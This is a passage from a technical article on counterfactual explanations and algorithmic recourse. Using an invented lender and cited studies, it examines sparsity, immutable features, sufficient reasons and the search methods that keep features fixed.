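| Nearest group | 81 | 26 | 12 | 90 | 3 |
| Adjusted reference | 78 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 69 | 10 | 117 | 100 | 1 |

The adjusted reference requires one fewer change than the average reference, but it requires a higher risk score and a lower card balance. The decision tree gives the sparsest answer, but it may be the least useful, because the applicant has already been late on some accounts and cannot reach 100 per cent until those accounts drop off the record. The external score is no easier to change directly. A small number of changes is therefore weak evidence that a person can make them.

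A sparse explanation also relies on everything else staying the same. Virgolin and Fracaros separate the features a person should change from those they should keep the same, and ask what happens when events beyond the person's control disturb either group. Suppose A aims for an income of 40 but gets only 38. The score is then 58, and A needs two more points. If A does earn 40 but a car repair raises the debt to 13, the score is 57, and the shortfall comes from a feature the explanation may not have mentioned.

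In tests on five datasets, Virgolin and Fracaros found that such setbacks often made the original plan take much more effort, and sometimes made success impossible. Searching from the start for explanations that can withstand setbacks greatly reduced the extra effort. This was easier for the features meant to change than for those meant to stay the same, which is a concern for sparse explanations because they leave most features unchanged. The nearest counterfactual can be especially fragile. In their example, treating a heart patient's vitamin deficiency is the smallest change that leads to a low-risk rating, but the result is so close to the cutoff that normal variation in the body could reverse it.

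People may also carry out only part of the advice, which *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) examines. With the lender, A still gains half of the missing points by getting half of the raise. But in a decision tree that splits on whether income is at least 40, earning 35 is no better than earning 30, so a person who gets halfway through one large change may gain nothing.

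Counting changed features can also be misleading because one action may change several of them. In the earlier example where A puts a fifth of any raise towards the debt, the explanation has an income of 38.3 and a debt of 8.3. A takes only one action, but a cap of one changed feature would exclude this explanation.

Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, argue that related features should change together. They think that a plain count can favour isolated changes that make little sense, because it ignores how features are connected. Their alternative charges for each pair of features that change at the same time:

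penalty = the sum over all pairs of W_ij × s(change in i) × s(change in j).

The function s is 0 for no change and rises quickly towards 1 as the change grows, so it acts as a smooth version of the count. In the simplest variant, W_ij is 1 − r_ij / r_max, where r_ij is the strength of the correlation between the two features and r_max is the strongest correlation in the data. If income and credit limit have the strongest correlation, 0.8, their weight is 0 and the search can change both without a penalty. If income and age have a correlation of 0.2, their weight is 0.75.

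This correction makes sense for features that normally rise and fall together, such as the two blood-pressure readings. But the formula ignores direction, so the penalty for raising income while lowering the credit limit is no higher than the penalty for raising both. Also, even when two features are correlated, changing one may not change the other. Kuriabov and colleagues designed the penalty mainly to diagnose a model's mistakes, and these limitations matter less for that purpose than for an applicant who has to act on the advice.

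### How many changes do people want?

Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual "good" if it changes one or two features and "bad" if it changes more. They took the idea from psychological experiments in which people learned unfamiliar categories more easily when items differed in a single feature. Other researchers justify sparsity by the limits of working memory. Keane and Smyth acknowledge that nobody had specifically tested the argument on explanations of AI decisions, so their limit of two is an assumption.

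A year later, *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 methods and concluded that the case for sparsity rested on intuition. Few researchers had named an ideal number of changes, and their suggestions ranged from one or two to between eight and 30. Only 36 of the 117 papers reviewed included a user study. The studies that had shown a general benefit from counterfactuals used explanations with one changed feature, so they could not show whether two or three would have been worse. The assumption persists in newer work such as *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026), which justifies a penalty on the number of changes by saying that users typically prefer minimal adjustments.

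The most direct evidence on how many features a counterfactual should change comes from experiments by Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm. Keane and colleagues report that participants rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one, while Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, put the preferred number from the group's work at three or four. Both accounts contradict the idea that fewer changes are always better. One of the group's own papers, Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence*, asked 164 participants to evaluate explanations and found concreteness, coherence and relevance decisive. One possible reading is that a single change might seem too thin to make a coherent story.

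More recent work casts doubt on the number of changed features as a measure of quality. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) showed 85 counterfactuals to 167 participants, who rated how understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying each one was, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. They compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including the number of changed features and the distance from the original. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining more measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

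This does not prove that sparsity is irrelevant to people. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect correlations of 0.5 or more but could easily miss smaller ones. The cases concerned mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and none was the participant's own. Nobody can change whether a mushroom is edible, so the mushroom ratings don't measure whether an explanation would help someone act.

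### Which changes do people understand?

The kind of feature in an explanation may matter as much as the number of features. Warren and colleagues tested 127 volunteers with a fictional app that judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used three continuous features (units drunk, body weight and drinking time) and two categorical ones (gender and whether the stomach was full). Participants first predicted the app's decisions for a series of people and received the correct answers. One group also saw counterfactual explanations, another saw causal ones such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units", and a control group saw only a description of the outcome. Participants then predicted the app's decisions in new cases without help.

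Participants who had seen counterfactual explanations predicted more accurately than the control group, but no more accurately than those who had seen causal explanations. They were still more satisfied and trusted the app more. Participants in general understood explanations about categorical features more readily than those about continuous ones. An L0 count gives a change to either type of feature the same weight, but a change from a "bad" to a "good" credit rating may be easier to understand than a rise from 3.4 to 4.6. A feature that is easy to understand is not always actionable, however, as one of the two categorical features was gender.

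Explanations that give a range can help people too. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 252 people to see explanations of imaginary loan refusals as either single points or regions, presented in numbers, sentences or pictures. The participants answered 12 questions about what would lead to approval. Those who saw regions understood the system significantly better, thought they understood it better, and were more confident in their answers. The choice of numbers, sentences or pictures affected how quickly people answered, but not how well they understood. Regions contain more information than points, so a shorter explanation is not necessarily clearer.

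Röber, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, describe experiments that compare subtypes of explanation as "largely nonexistent". There is also little direct evidence on how much people value actionability. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, propose that actionability is a primary need of people affected by AI decisions, and that explanations could soften their negative reactions. Actionability is also hard to measure. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) found that participants' roles in a scenario significantly affected their ratings, so a bystander's ratings may differ from those of a refused applicant.

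### Do people get better results?

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested both what people do with an explanation and what they think of it. Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had a rating from zero to five stars in four skills, and each course would add one star. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters. They earned a bonus if the new application would succeed, and a larger one if the plan was faster.

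Participants saw a counterfactual (the nearest set of ratings that would have led to acceptance) in half of the tasks and reason codes (a list of the three most important skills, in order) in the other half. The model that produced the explanations had no information about the course timetable. In the "aligned" tasks, the student could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In the "misaligned" tasks, these courses took three semesters, although another successful plan took two.

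The analysis of the first experiment included 100 participants. The last column of the table gives the effect size r. Researchers usually call an r of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Result | Counterfactual | Reason codes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful applications | 78.5% | 77.2% | 0.06, not significant |
| Semesters needed, aligned | 2.00 | 2.08 | 0.38 |
| Semesters needed, misaligned | 2.90 | 2.47 | 0.61 |

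Counterfactuals did not lead to more successful applications. They saved participants a little time when the timetable suited the suggested courses, but otherwise delayed them by almost half a semester. Most participants followed the suggestions closely, even when this meant a delay. When given reason codes, they more often weighed the courses against the time available. Yet 74 per cent said they preferred counterfactuals.

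In a second experiment, showing how much each skill mattered did not improve results over reason codes. A third experiment gave participants two counterfactuals instead of one. More applications succeeded than with reason codes, but the successful plans still took longer in the misaligned tasks. A second counterfactual helps only if it fits the circumstances that the model does not account for.

Upadhyay and colleagues did not vary the number of features each explanation changed, so their results do not show whether one change is better than three. But the results weaken the case for using people's ratings to choose the number of changes, as the Ulm experiments did, because most participants preferred the format that led to slower plans when the timetable did not fit. A proper test would give people explanations with different numbers of changes, include obstacles missing from the model's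 inputs, and record who gets the desired decision and how long it takes.

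## How do the constraints change the set of valid counterfactuals?

Fixing features and limiting the number of changes both remove points from the valid set, and with only three features we can picture which ones. Each possible customer of the invented lender is a point in a block whose sides are the ranges of age, income and debt. A flat surface, where the score is exactly 60, cuts through the block. The lender approves every point on this surface or on its higher-scoring side, which is about 61 per cent of the block.

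Applicant B is 20 years old, earns 30 and owes 10. The score is 40, so B is 20 points short.

### Slices of the approved region

If B's age has to stay at 20, only the points with that age remain. They form a rectangular slice of the block, with income along one side and debt along the other. The lender approves the points where income exceeds debt by at least 40, which make up 35 per cent of the rectangle. For a 60-year-old, the approved share is 75 per cent. These are shares of possible combinations of income and debt, not of real customers, but they show that fixing age leaves a young applicant with far fewer options than an older one.

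In symbols, let V be the approved region, x the person's point and F the set of fixed features. The valid set is then

V ∩ {x′ : x′_j = x_j for every feature j in F}.

Each additional fixed feature removes one dimension from the space of possible counterfactuals. With age and debt both fixed, only B's income can change, and B is approved at an income of 50 or more.

A cap on the number of changes limits how many features can change but leaves open which ones. If B may change one feature, B can move along an age line, an income line or a debt line, all of which pass through B's present point. The age line enters the approved region at age 40 and the income line at an income of 50. The debt line never enters it, because clearing the debt only brings the score to 50. If B may change two features, B can move within any of three rectangles, one for each pair of features. In general, a cap of k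 allows one slice for each way of choosing k features, and the permitted points are the union of these slices. With 20 changeable features and a cap of two, there are 190 rectangles.

Both constraints fit into one formula, which Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *When Bits Break Recourse*, use to test whether advice still works after a company compresses its model. The permitted actions are

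A(x) = {a : a_j = 0 for every immutable j, lower limits ≤ x + a ≤ upper limits, ‖a‖₀ ≤ k}.

The valid set consists of the points x + a that lie in the approved region.

A union of slices is hard to search because it is nonconvex, meaning that a point between two members of the set can lie outside it. B could get approved at age 40 with nothing else changed, or with an income of 50 and nothing else changed. The point halfway between them has an age of 30 and an income of 40. The lender would approve it, but it changes two features and so breaks a cap of one. *Reservoir Zero-Coordinatewise Projected Subspace Search for Minimization Over Sparse Symmetric Sets* (2026) describes optimisation under such caps as combinatorial as well, because it requires choosing which features may move before choosing how far to move them. Because of the set's shape, a box in which every point obeys the cap must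 lie within a single slice.

One shortcut is to search only a few of the slices. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for finding explanations that hold across several similarly accurate models, ranks the features by their influence on the model. It lets only the top feature change, then the top two, and so on until it finds a good enough explanation. With 20 features, it searches at most 20 slices. The result can include unnecessary features. If debt came first in B's ranking and income second, the search would fail with debt alone and then succeed with both, although income alone would have been enough.

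All this applies only to a hard cap on the number of changed features. A preference for fewer changes, as in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026), does not change which counterfactuals are valid.

### How much further away is the nearest point?

Adding a constraint can only remove valid counterfactuals, so the distance to the nearest one either stays the same or increases. The table shows this for B.

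| Constraints | Nearest valid point (age, income, debt) | Straight-line distance | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7, 36.7, 3.3 | 11.5 | 20 |
| Age fixed | 20, 40, 0 | 14.1 | 20 |
| Age fixed, one change allowed | 20, 50, 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Age and income fixed | none | | |

Raising the score by one point takes one unit of change, so B's changes must add up to at least 20. The straight-line distance is shortest when B spreads them evenly across the n free features. Each feature then changes by 20/n, and the distance is 20/√n, which grows as fewer features are free. The smallest possible sum of changes stays at 20 until the valid set is empty, because one more unit of income raises the score as much as one more year of age. The effect of a constraint therefore depends on how one measures distance, and an analyst who looked only at the last column would see no change until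 B had no valid counterfactuals left.

In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) used a standard set of US census records to measure how much further away the nearest counterfactual is when age cannot change. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and took 500 people to whom it gave an unfavourable prediction. When the nearest counterfactual changed a person's age, the researchers searched again with age fixed. Their method provably finds the nearest counterfactual to within a tiny tolerance, so any increase in distance comes from the constraint and not from a poor search.

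| What the distance measures | People whose nearest counterfactual changed their age | Average increase in distance with age fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed features | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Sum of the changes | 20.4% | 100.3% |
| Largest single change | 84.4% | 32.8% |

The number of changed features hardly rose. Of the 66 people in the first row, 27 could get the other prediction by changing only their occupation or only their capital gains, so a single permitted change replaced the forbidden one. But the average distance, measured as the sum of the sizes of the changes, doubled. In the last row, a search can change extra features without increasing the distance as long as none of them changes more than the largest one, which probably explains why it used age so often.

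Karimi and colleagues also tried a simpler method that returns the nearest real person in the data with the other prediction. When distance was measured as the sum of the changes, this person differed in age from the original person in 92 per cent of cases, and requiring the same age increased the distance by 246 per cent on average. Fixing a feature such as age may leave only a few people in a dataset to choose from, although the whole feature space still contains infinitely many points that meet the constraint.

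Tightening the constraints cannot reduce any one person's distance to their nearest valid counterfactual, but it can reduce the average distance, because the average leaves out anyone without a valid counterfactual. The average fell slightly in the exhaustive search by Budde and colleagues when applicants could change one feature instead of two. Some of that search's failures occurred because results also had to be plausible, which adds another set to intersect with the others. Without this requirement, the search succeeded more often, but its success still declined as the researchers fixed more features.

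### Which features guarantee the refusal?

B has no valid counterfactual once age and income are both fixed. With an age of 20 and an income of 30, B can score at most 50, so the lender will refuse B whatever the debt. Age and income are therefore a sufficient reason for the refusal, meaning that their current values guarantee it whatever values the other features take.

No valid counterfactual exists exactly when the fixed features form a sufficient reason for the refusal, meaning that they guarantee it whatever values the other features take. Otherwise, some combination of values for the other features leads to approval, and that combination is a valid counterfactual.

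*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses "sufficient reason" only for sets from which no feature can be dropped. We call such a set a *minimal* sufficient reason. All three of B's features together also guarantee the refusal, but they are not minimal, because age and income guarantee it without debt.

A minimal change set is a set of features that B can change to get approved, where changing only some of them would not be enough. B has two, age alone and income alone. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal change sets. This means that each minimal sufficient reason includes at least one feature from every minimal change set, and would miss one of those sets if any feature were removed. Likewise, the minimal change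 sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons.

A sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every change set. Otherwise, B could get approved by changing the features in some change set while every feature in the sufficient reason kept its present value, which contradicts the fact that those values guarantee a refusal. Conversely, if a group of features includes one from every change set, the features outside the group contain no complete change set. Changing them therefore cannot alter the decision, so the group is a sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues derived this result from Raymond Reiter's theory of fault diagnosis, published in the 1980s, which relates sets of conflicting assumptions to the sets that one must give up to remove every conflict.

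The table applies this to A, whose score is 50, and to B. In the last row, B cannot earn more than 45.

| Applicant | Highest possible income | Minimal change sets | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | {age}, {income}, {debt} | {age, income, debt} |
| B | 100 | {age}, {income} | {age, income} |
| B | 45 | {age}, {income, debt} | {age, income}, {age, debt} |

Whichever two features are fixed, changing the third is enough to reverse A's refusal. With the lower income limit, B can no longer get approved just by earning more, since 45 − 10 + 20 is 55, but can still get approved by also clearing the debt. If age is fixed, that combination is the only one left, and a cap of one change would rule it out. In general, a valid counterfactual with at most k changes exists exactly when some minimal change set contains no fixed features and has at most k members.

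The relationship between sufficient reasons and change sets can also reveal a missing explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook model that predicts whether someone will read an online post. It predicts "skips" for long posts and for short follow-up posts by unknown authors. For a short post by a known author that starts a new thread, the paper gives "short and new" as the only minimal sufficient reason for the prediction "reads", but "short and by a known author" also guarantees that prediction. The prediction changes if the post becomes long, or if it becomes both a follow-up and by an unknown author. A sufficient reason must include a feature from each of these two change sets, so it needs the length and either the thread or the author.

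It also follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. With the original income limit, B's debt belongs to no set of either kind. Clearing the debt would still help B, because with age fixed, doing so lowers the income B needs from 50 to 40. The minimal sets show which changes are indispensable, but not which would make other changes easier.

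### The same test for bias

Darwiche and Hirth found a counterpart to the test for an empty valid set while studying discrimination. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex, could alter it, and they prove that a decision is biased exactly when every minimal sufficient reason for it contains at least one protected feature.

In their example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich town. His admission has two minimal sufficient reasons: he has good grades and is male, or he has good grades and comes from a rich town. If the college treats sex and home town as protected, each reason contains a protected feature, so the decision is biased. Reversing the decision through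 these two features would require changing both, because either one is enough to admit Bob given his good grades.

Replacing "protected" with "changeable" in the theorem gives a condition for recourse. A person can reverse a decision exactly when every minimal sufficient reason contains at least one feature they can change. Darwiche and Hirth prove their version for yes-or-no features, but the argument does not require features to be yes-or-no.

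A person may have a very large number of minimal sufficient reasons, but the test does not require listing them. It only requires holding the fixed features at their present values and checking whether any values of the others lead to approval. For a linear model like the lender's, the software can check this by giving each free feature its most favourable value. For a neural network, even this check can be hard.

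### The ranges behind the test

The test assumes that the free features can take any value in their ranges, in any combination, so its result depends on how those ranges are set. Age and income guarantee B's refusal only because debt cannot go below 0. If the lender recorded savings as negative debt, B could save 10, reach a debt of −10 and get approved with the same age and income.

Ustun and colleagues describe the two extremes for linear models. If no feature has limits, everyone can get approved as long as the model uses at least one changeable feature. If all features have limits, a single immutable feature may leave some people with no way to get approved. But when only age is fixed, everyone the invented lender refuses can still get approved, since even an 18-year-old is approved with an income of 42 and no debt.

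If the ranges are wider than what a person can really do, the check is certain to be right only when it rejects a combination. A combination it approves may still be out of reach, for example if it requires an income of 50 and the person can earn at most 45. Narrowing the ranges corrects this, as in the last row of the table for A and B, but narrower ranges still cannot capture constraints that link several features.

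### Changed, kept and free

The tests so far show whether an explanation exists and which features it has to change, but not which other features the person has to keep as they are.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation weakly valid if its new values change the decision when everything else stays the same, and strongly valid if they change it whatever the other values are. They prove that no method can always provide a strongly valid explanation made up only of new values. Consider a model that approves people who answer "yes" to exactly one of two questions. Someone who answered "no" to both would be approved after switching one answer, but refused again after switching both. A strongly valid explanation for this person therefore has to include the answer that stays "no".

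In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) sort the features into three groups. Changed features take new values, kept features stay the same, and free features can take any value without affecting the new decision. They call the result a conjunctive counterfactual explanation because it is a list of conditions joined by "and".

Their example has three yes-or-no features, which we can think of as having a job, savings and a guarantor. The model approves applicants who have both a job and savings, or who have a guarantor. It refuses an applicant who has only a job, and this refusal has two explanations, because adding either savings or a guarantor would lead to approval.

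| Changed | Kept | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Get savings | Job | Guarantor |
| Find a guarantor | Nothing | Job, savings |

An ordinary counterfactual would present both the savings and the guarantor as a single change. The table shows that the savings only help an applicant who stays in work, while the guarantor would be enough even if the applicant lost the job.

The algorithm has two steps, and both query a solver, a program that can search all possible values for one that works or prove that none does.

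The first step looks for a minimal change set. The algorithm starts with every feature allowed to change and goes through them one by one. For each feature, a solver checks whether the decision could still change if this feature were also fixed at its present value. If so, the algorithm fixes the feature and stores the approved point that the solver found. If not, the feature stays in the change set. Suppose the order is job, guarantor, savings. The algorithm can fix the job, because savings or a guarantor would still lead to approval. It can also fix the guarantor, because savings are enough. It cannot fix the savings as well, because then nothing could change. The change set is therefore savings, and the stored point has a job, savings and no guarantor.

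The second step starts from the stored point and goes through the unchanged features one at a time. It releases a feature if the new decision would hold for every value of that feature and of those already released. The model would reject an applicant with savings but no job, so the job feature must stay fixed. An applicant with a job and savings gets the same decision with or without a guarantor, so the guarantor feature is released.

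The second step does not need to test the changed features. If one of them could take any value without affecting the new decision, it could also keep its old value. A smaller change would then have been enough, which contradicts the result of the first step.

The order in which features are tested affects the advice. If the first step had tested the savings before the guarantor, it would have recommended finding a guarantor. A minimal change set also doesn't always contain the fewest possible features. When B can earn at most 45, changing income and debt together is minimal because neither change works alone, even though changing only age would work. An algorithm that tests age first will hold age fixed and return income and debt.

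The stored point also matters. Suppose the first step selects income for B. The solver may return any income that leads to approval, and a higher one leaves B with less to keep.

| New income | Age | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | keep at 20 | keep at 10 |
| 52 | free | keep at 10 |
| 90 | keep at 20 | free |
| 92 | free | free |

At 90, the algorithm could instead free age and keep debt, but it cannot free both, because an 18-year-old who owes 50 would score 58. B can therefore choose between a smaller raise that depends on everything else staying the same and a much larger one that does not. Ignatiev and colleagues offer an optional step that moves the stored point further from the border between the two decisions, so that the second step can free more features. An applicant could then be told to do more than necessary.

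These explanations are also less flexible than a box, because they give single values for debt and the new income instead of ranges. "Keep debt at 10" doesn't cover lower debts, although owing less would be at least as good. This matters less for models built from decision trees, which treat all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike.

### Where a person's own limits could enter

The algorithm finds the kept features without any information about which features are immutable. It has no constraint on B's age, so in its first step it could just as well have changed B's age to 40 and kept income and debt. "Kept" means that the new decision may depend on the feature staying as it is, regardless of whether the person could change it.

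The algorithm could handle a user's immutable features with a small change to its first step. This is an inference from the definitions, as Ignatiev and colleagues neither describe nor test it. The algorithm would keep the immutable features fixed at their present values throughout. It would first check whether any values of the remaining features alter the decision. If none do, the immutable features form a sufficient reason for the refusal, and the software can report that no counterfactual exists. Otherwise, the algorithm would continue as before. The resulting change set would still be minimal, because any smaller set within it would also exclude the immutable features, and the algorithm would have found that changing only that smaller set does not alter the decision.

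The second step could stay the same. It might then put an immutable feature in either the kept or the free group, and either result would be informative. If B's age is free, the advice will still hold after B's next birthday. If age is kept, the explanation doesn't guarantee that the advice will hold at any other age, even though getting older would help with this lender.

### What 3,755 predictions show

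Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 21 public datasets with between 7 and 60 features, using up to 200 cases from each, for a total of 3,755 predictions. They explained two models for each dataset, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network. The algorithm always finished.

| | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed, mean (median) | 1.97 (1) | 2.06 (1) |
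| Features kept, mean (median) | 8.24 (7) | 20.58 (17) |
| Average share of features left free | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Explanations with no free feature | 0.2% | 21.8% |
| Average time | 2.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

At least half of the explanations changed only one feature, but for the neural networks the typical explanation also required 17 others to stay exactly the same. More than a fifth had a guarantee that covered only a single point. Judged by the number of changed features, these explanations would be excellent, although almost any unplanned event in a person's life could take that person outside the guarantee. The optional step helped a little, raising the free share for neural networks to 22.2 per cent and reducing the single-point explanations to 11.8 per cent.

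The figure for tree ensembles is somewhat inflated because it includes free features that the model doesn't use. In one dataset on DNA sequences, 98 per cent of the 58 features were free, but the model used only one feature. On average, 48.9 per cent of the features that the tree ensembles used were free.

The researchers compared their explanations with those of three methods that return single points. DiCE, in the version they used, samples random changes and then undoes some of them to make the result sparser. Growing Spheres samples points in wider and wider shells around the original case. The third is the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which the conjunctive explanation changed no more features than the other method.

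| Model | Method | Valid points found | Features changed, mean | Conjunctive explanation changes no more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.31 | 87% |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.51 | 95% |
| Trees | Wachter and colleagues | 3,461 | 20.59 | 100% |
| Networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 | 80% |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 | 97% |
| Networks | Wachter and colleagues | 3,357 | 20.12 | 99.7% |

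DiCE is a more informative comparison than the method of Wachter and colleagues, which minimises the size of the changes rather than their number. On average, DiCE does nearly as well as the conjunctive explanations, and it takes about a quarter of the time on tree ensembles. It sometimes finds sparser explanations. For the neural network trained on the DNA data, DiCE changed 4.2 features on average, while the conjunctive explanations changed 6.1. This can happen because the conjunctive algorithm guarantees a minimal change set, which is not necessarily the smallest one.

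The researchers also ran the second step on the points from the other methods, this time allowing it to release changed features too. For tree ensembles, it released at least one changed feature in 22.6 per cent of DiCE's explanations and 99.2 per cent of those from the method of Wachter and colleagues. These explanations included at least one unnecessary change, because a released feature can take any value, including its original one.

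In a separate test on the tree ensembles, the researchers tried to list every point that reverses the decision with the fewest possible changes, which is one way to make precise the philosophers' "closest possible worlds". The search had not finished after five minutes in 428 of the 3,755 cases. When it did finish, the list had a median of 19 entries and in one case 17,697. A single explanation with a guarantee is much quicker to find, but it shows the applicant only one of the available ways to reverse the decision.

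None of these tests treated any feature as immutable, and the main comparison did not measure the size of the changes. The definition of a conjunctive explanation does not include distance, so an explanation that changes only income could set it to 100 when 50 would have been enough. Many of the datasets concern subjects such as wine, handwritten digits or radio signals, where nobody needs to act on the advice. The results therefore support the claim that a guarantee over a region usually does not require changing more features than a single point does, but they do not show how often a person could make the change.

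## How do search methods keep a feature fixed?

Keeping an applicant's age fixed adds only one condition to the search, x′_age = x_age, but programs enforce it in very different ways. They can produce a loophole, which is an output that breaks an actionability constraint, such as advice to be older. They can also have a blindspot, which is a failure to find a permitted change that exists. A method with no loopholes can still have many blindspots, and an applicant who receives no advice usually won't know whether any was possible.

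### Masks and projections

Many methods use the gradient (slope) of the model's score to move every feature a little at each step toward the desired prediction. To keep some features fixed, the program uses a mask, a list with m_j = 1 for each fixed feature and m_j = 0 for the rest. It multiplies each feature's step by 1 − m_j, so a fixed feature never moves.

Without a mask, this search changes A's age, income and debt by about 3.3 each. With age masked, each step raises income by 1 and lowers debt by 1. After five steps, A is still 30, earns 35, owes 5 and gets approved.

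After each step, a projection enforces limits by moving any feature that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. For example, if A cannot bring the debt below 7, the program resets any lower value to 7.

| Step | Age | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 7 | 56 |
| 4, before projection | 30 | 34 | 6 | 58 |
| 4, after projection | 30 | 34 | 7 | 57 |
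| 7 | 30 | 37 | 7 | 60 |

*ElliCE* uses masks for immutable features and projections to enforce ranges, including one-way rules such as education that cannot fall. In an example from the German credit data, its search first produced a counterfactual that changed the applicant's age. The researchers then fixed the immutable features and asked for changes to fewer features. The new counterfactual had a smaller loan over a shorter period, but required a larger change overall. Because the researchers added both restrictions at once, the example does not show how much of the extra distance came from fixing age.

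A mask guarantees that the feature stays fixed, but not that the search succeeds. The lender's score rises steadily in one direction, so the search can't get stuck at a low peak. A neural network's score can have many peaks, and a search may stop at one that is too low for approval even though another is high enough. *ElliCE* proves that its search problem has at most one nearest solution when the model is linear, but for neural networks this guarantee does not extend to the original features. Gradient searches also need a model whose output changes smoothly, which rules out ordinary decision trees.

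The mask can also act on a finished proposal. Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *RealAC*, train a neural network that receives a person's features, the desired decision and the mask, and proposes a complete new point x̂. The software then combines the proposal with the person's present values:

x′_j = m_j × x_j + (1 − m_j) × x̂_j for every feature j.

The combined point keeps the old value of each fixed feature and takes the proposed value of each free one. Restoring the fixed values can undo the approval. For example, if the network proposed an age of 33.3, an income of 33.3 and a debt of 6.7 for A, restoring A's age would lower the score from 60 to 56.7. Arefeen and colleagues therefore train the network on the model's decision about the combined point. They also penalise it for proposing changes to fixed features, so that it learns to change the free features instead.

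In tests on five datasets, with the fixed features chosen at random, between 98 and 100 per cent of the network's explanations got the desired decision. On one simulated dataset with 13 numerical features, the tests also varied how many were fixed. Results stayed good with up to six fixed, but fixing more features generally led to larger changes and fewer successes. The experiment cannot distinguish failures caused by blindspots from cases in which no answer was left.

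Their network also learns which features tend to vary together and is meant to preserve those patterns, but it has difficulty with exact relationships. In another of their simulated datasets, two features always add up to 100, so fixing one should fix the other. But if the mask lists only the first, the second can still change.

### Penalties

A penalty leaves the feature free and makes changing it more expensive. Suppose the search for A minimises

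(1 + w) × (change in age)² + (change in income)² + (change in debt)²,

where w is the extra weight on age. The nearest approved point is then as follows.

| Extra weight w | Change in age | Change in income | Change in debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.33 | +3.33 | −3.33 |
| 9 | +0.48 | +4.76 | −4.76 |
| 99 | +0.05 | +4.98 | −4.98 |

The change in age shrinks but never reaches zero. Rounding it to zero does not help, because with w = 9 and an age of exactly 30, the score would be 59.5 and the lender would still refuse.

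With the L1 distance, a high enough weight on age keeps A at 30 as long as changes to income and debt can supply the missing ten points. But if A can earn at most 5 more and repay at most 3, these changes only bring the score to 58, and A would have to be 32 to gain the other two points. A search that requires approval will return that answer however high the weight is. A penalty can therefore fail when the person has no other options, which is when false advice does the most harm.

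*ACE* strictly excludes changes to immutable features, but it uses a penalty to pull its search towards the border between the two decisions. A penalty does less harm here than it would for immutable features, because a point just short of the border may need only a slightly larger raise. Penalties also suit the soft limits described earlier.

### Sampling the permitted features, or filtering afterwards

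Some methods try many candidate points and keep the best ones. In DiCE, the user can list the features that may vary, and the program changes only those. If age is not on the list, every candidate keeps the person's present age. One version of DiCE uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a group of candidates, alters and recombines them, keeps the most promising and repeats. This approach uses only the model's predictions, so it works with both trees and neural networks.

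The alternative is to let the search change any feature and then filter out results that break a constraint. A filter is easy to add to existing software and can check any rule, including rules that link several features. For example, it can reject a counterfactual in which an unemployed person works 40 hours a week. However, the search wastes computation on results that the filter discards.

Suppose a program draws 1,000 imaginary customers at random, with ages in whole years from 18 to 75, then keeps only those who are 30, like A. About 17 will remain, and the lender will approve about eight of them. If the filter must also match A's sex and one of five equally common regions, fewer than one approved customer will remain on average. If the program instead fixes age at 30 from the start and draws only income and debt, the lender will approve about 450 of the 1,000. Real search methods stay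 closer to the person than random draws do and waste fewer results, but each extra fixed feature still reduces the share that passes the filter.

Neither approach can prove that no answer exists unless the permitted features have so few possible values that the program can try every combination. Otherwise, the program might still find an answer with more attempts.

### Copying from real people

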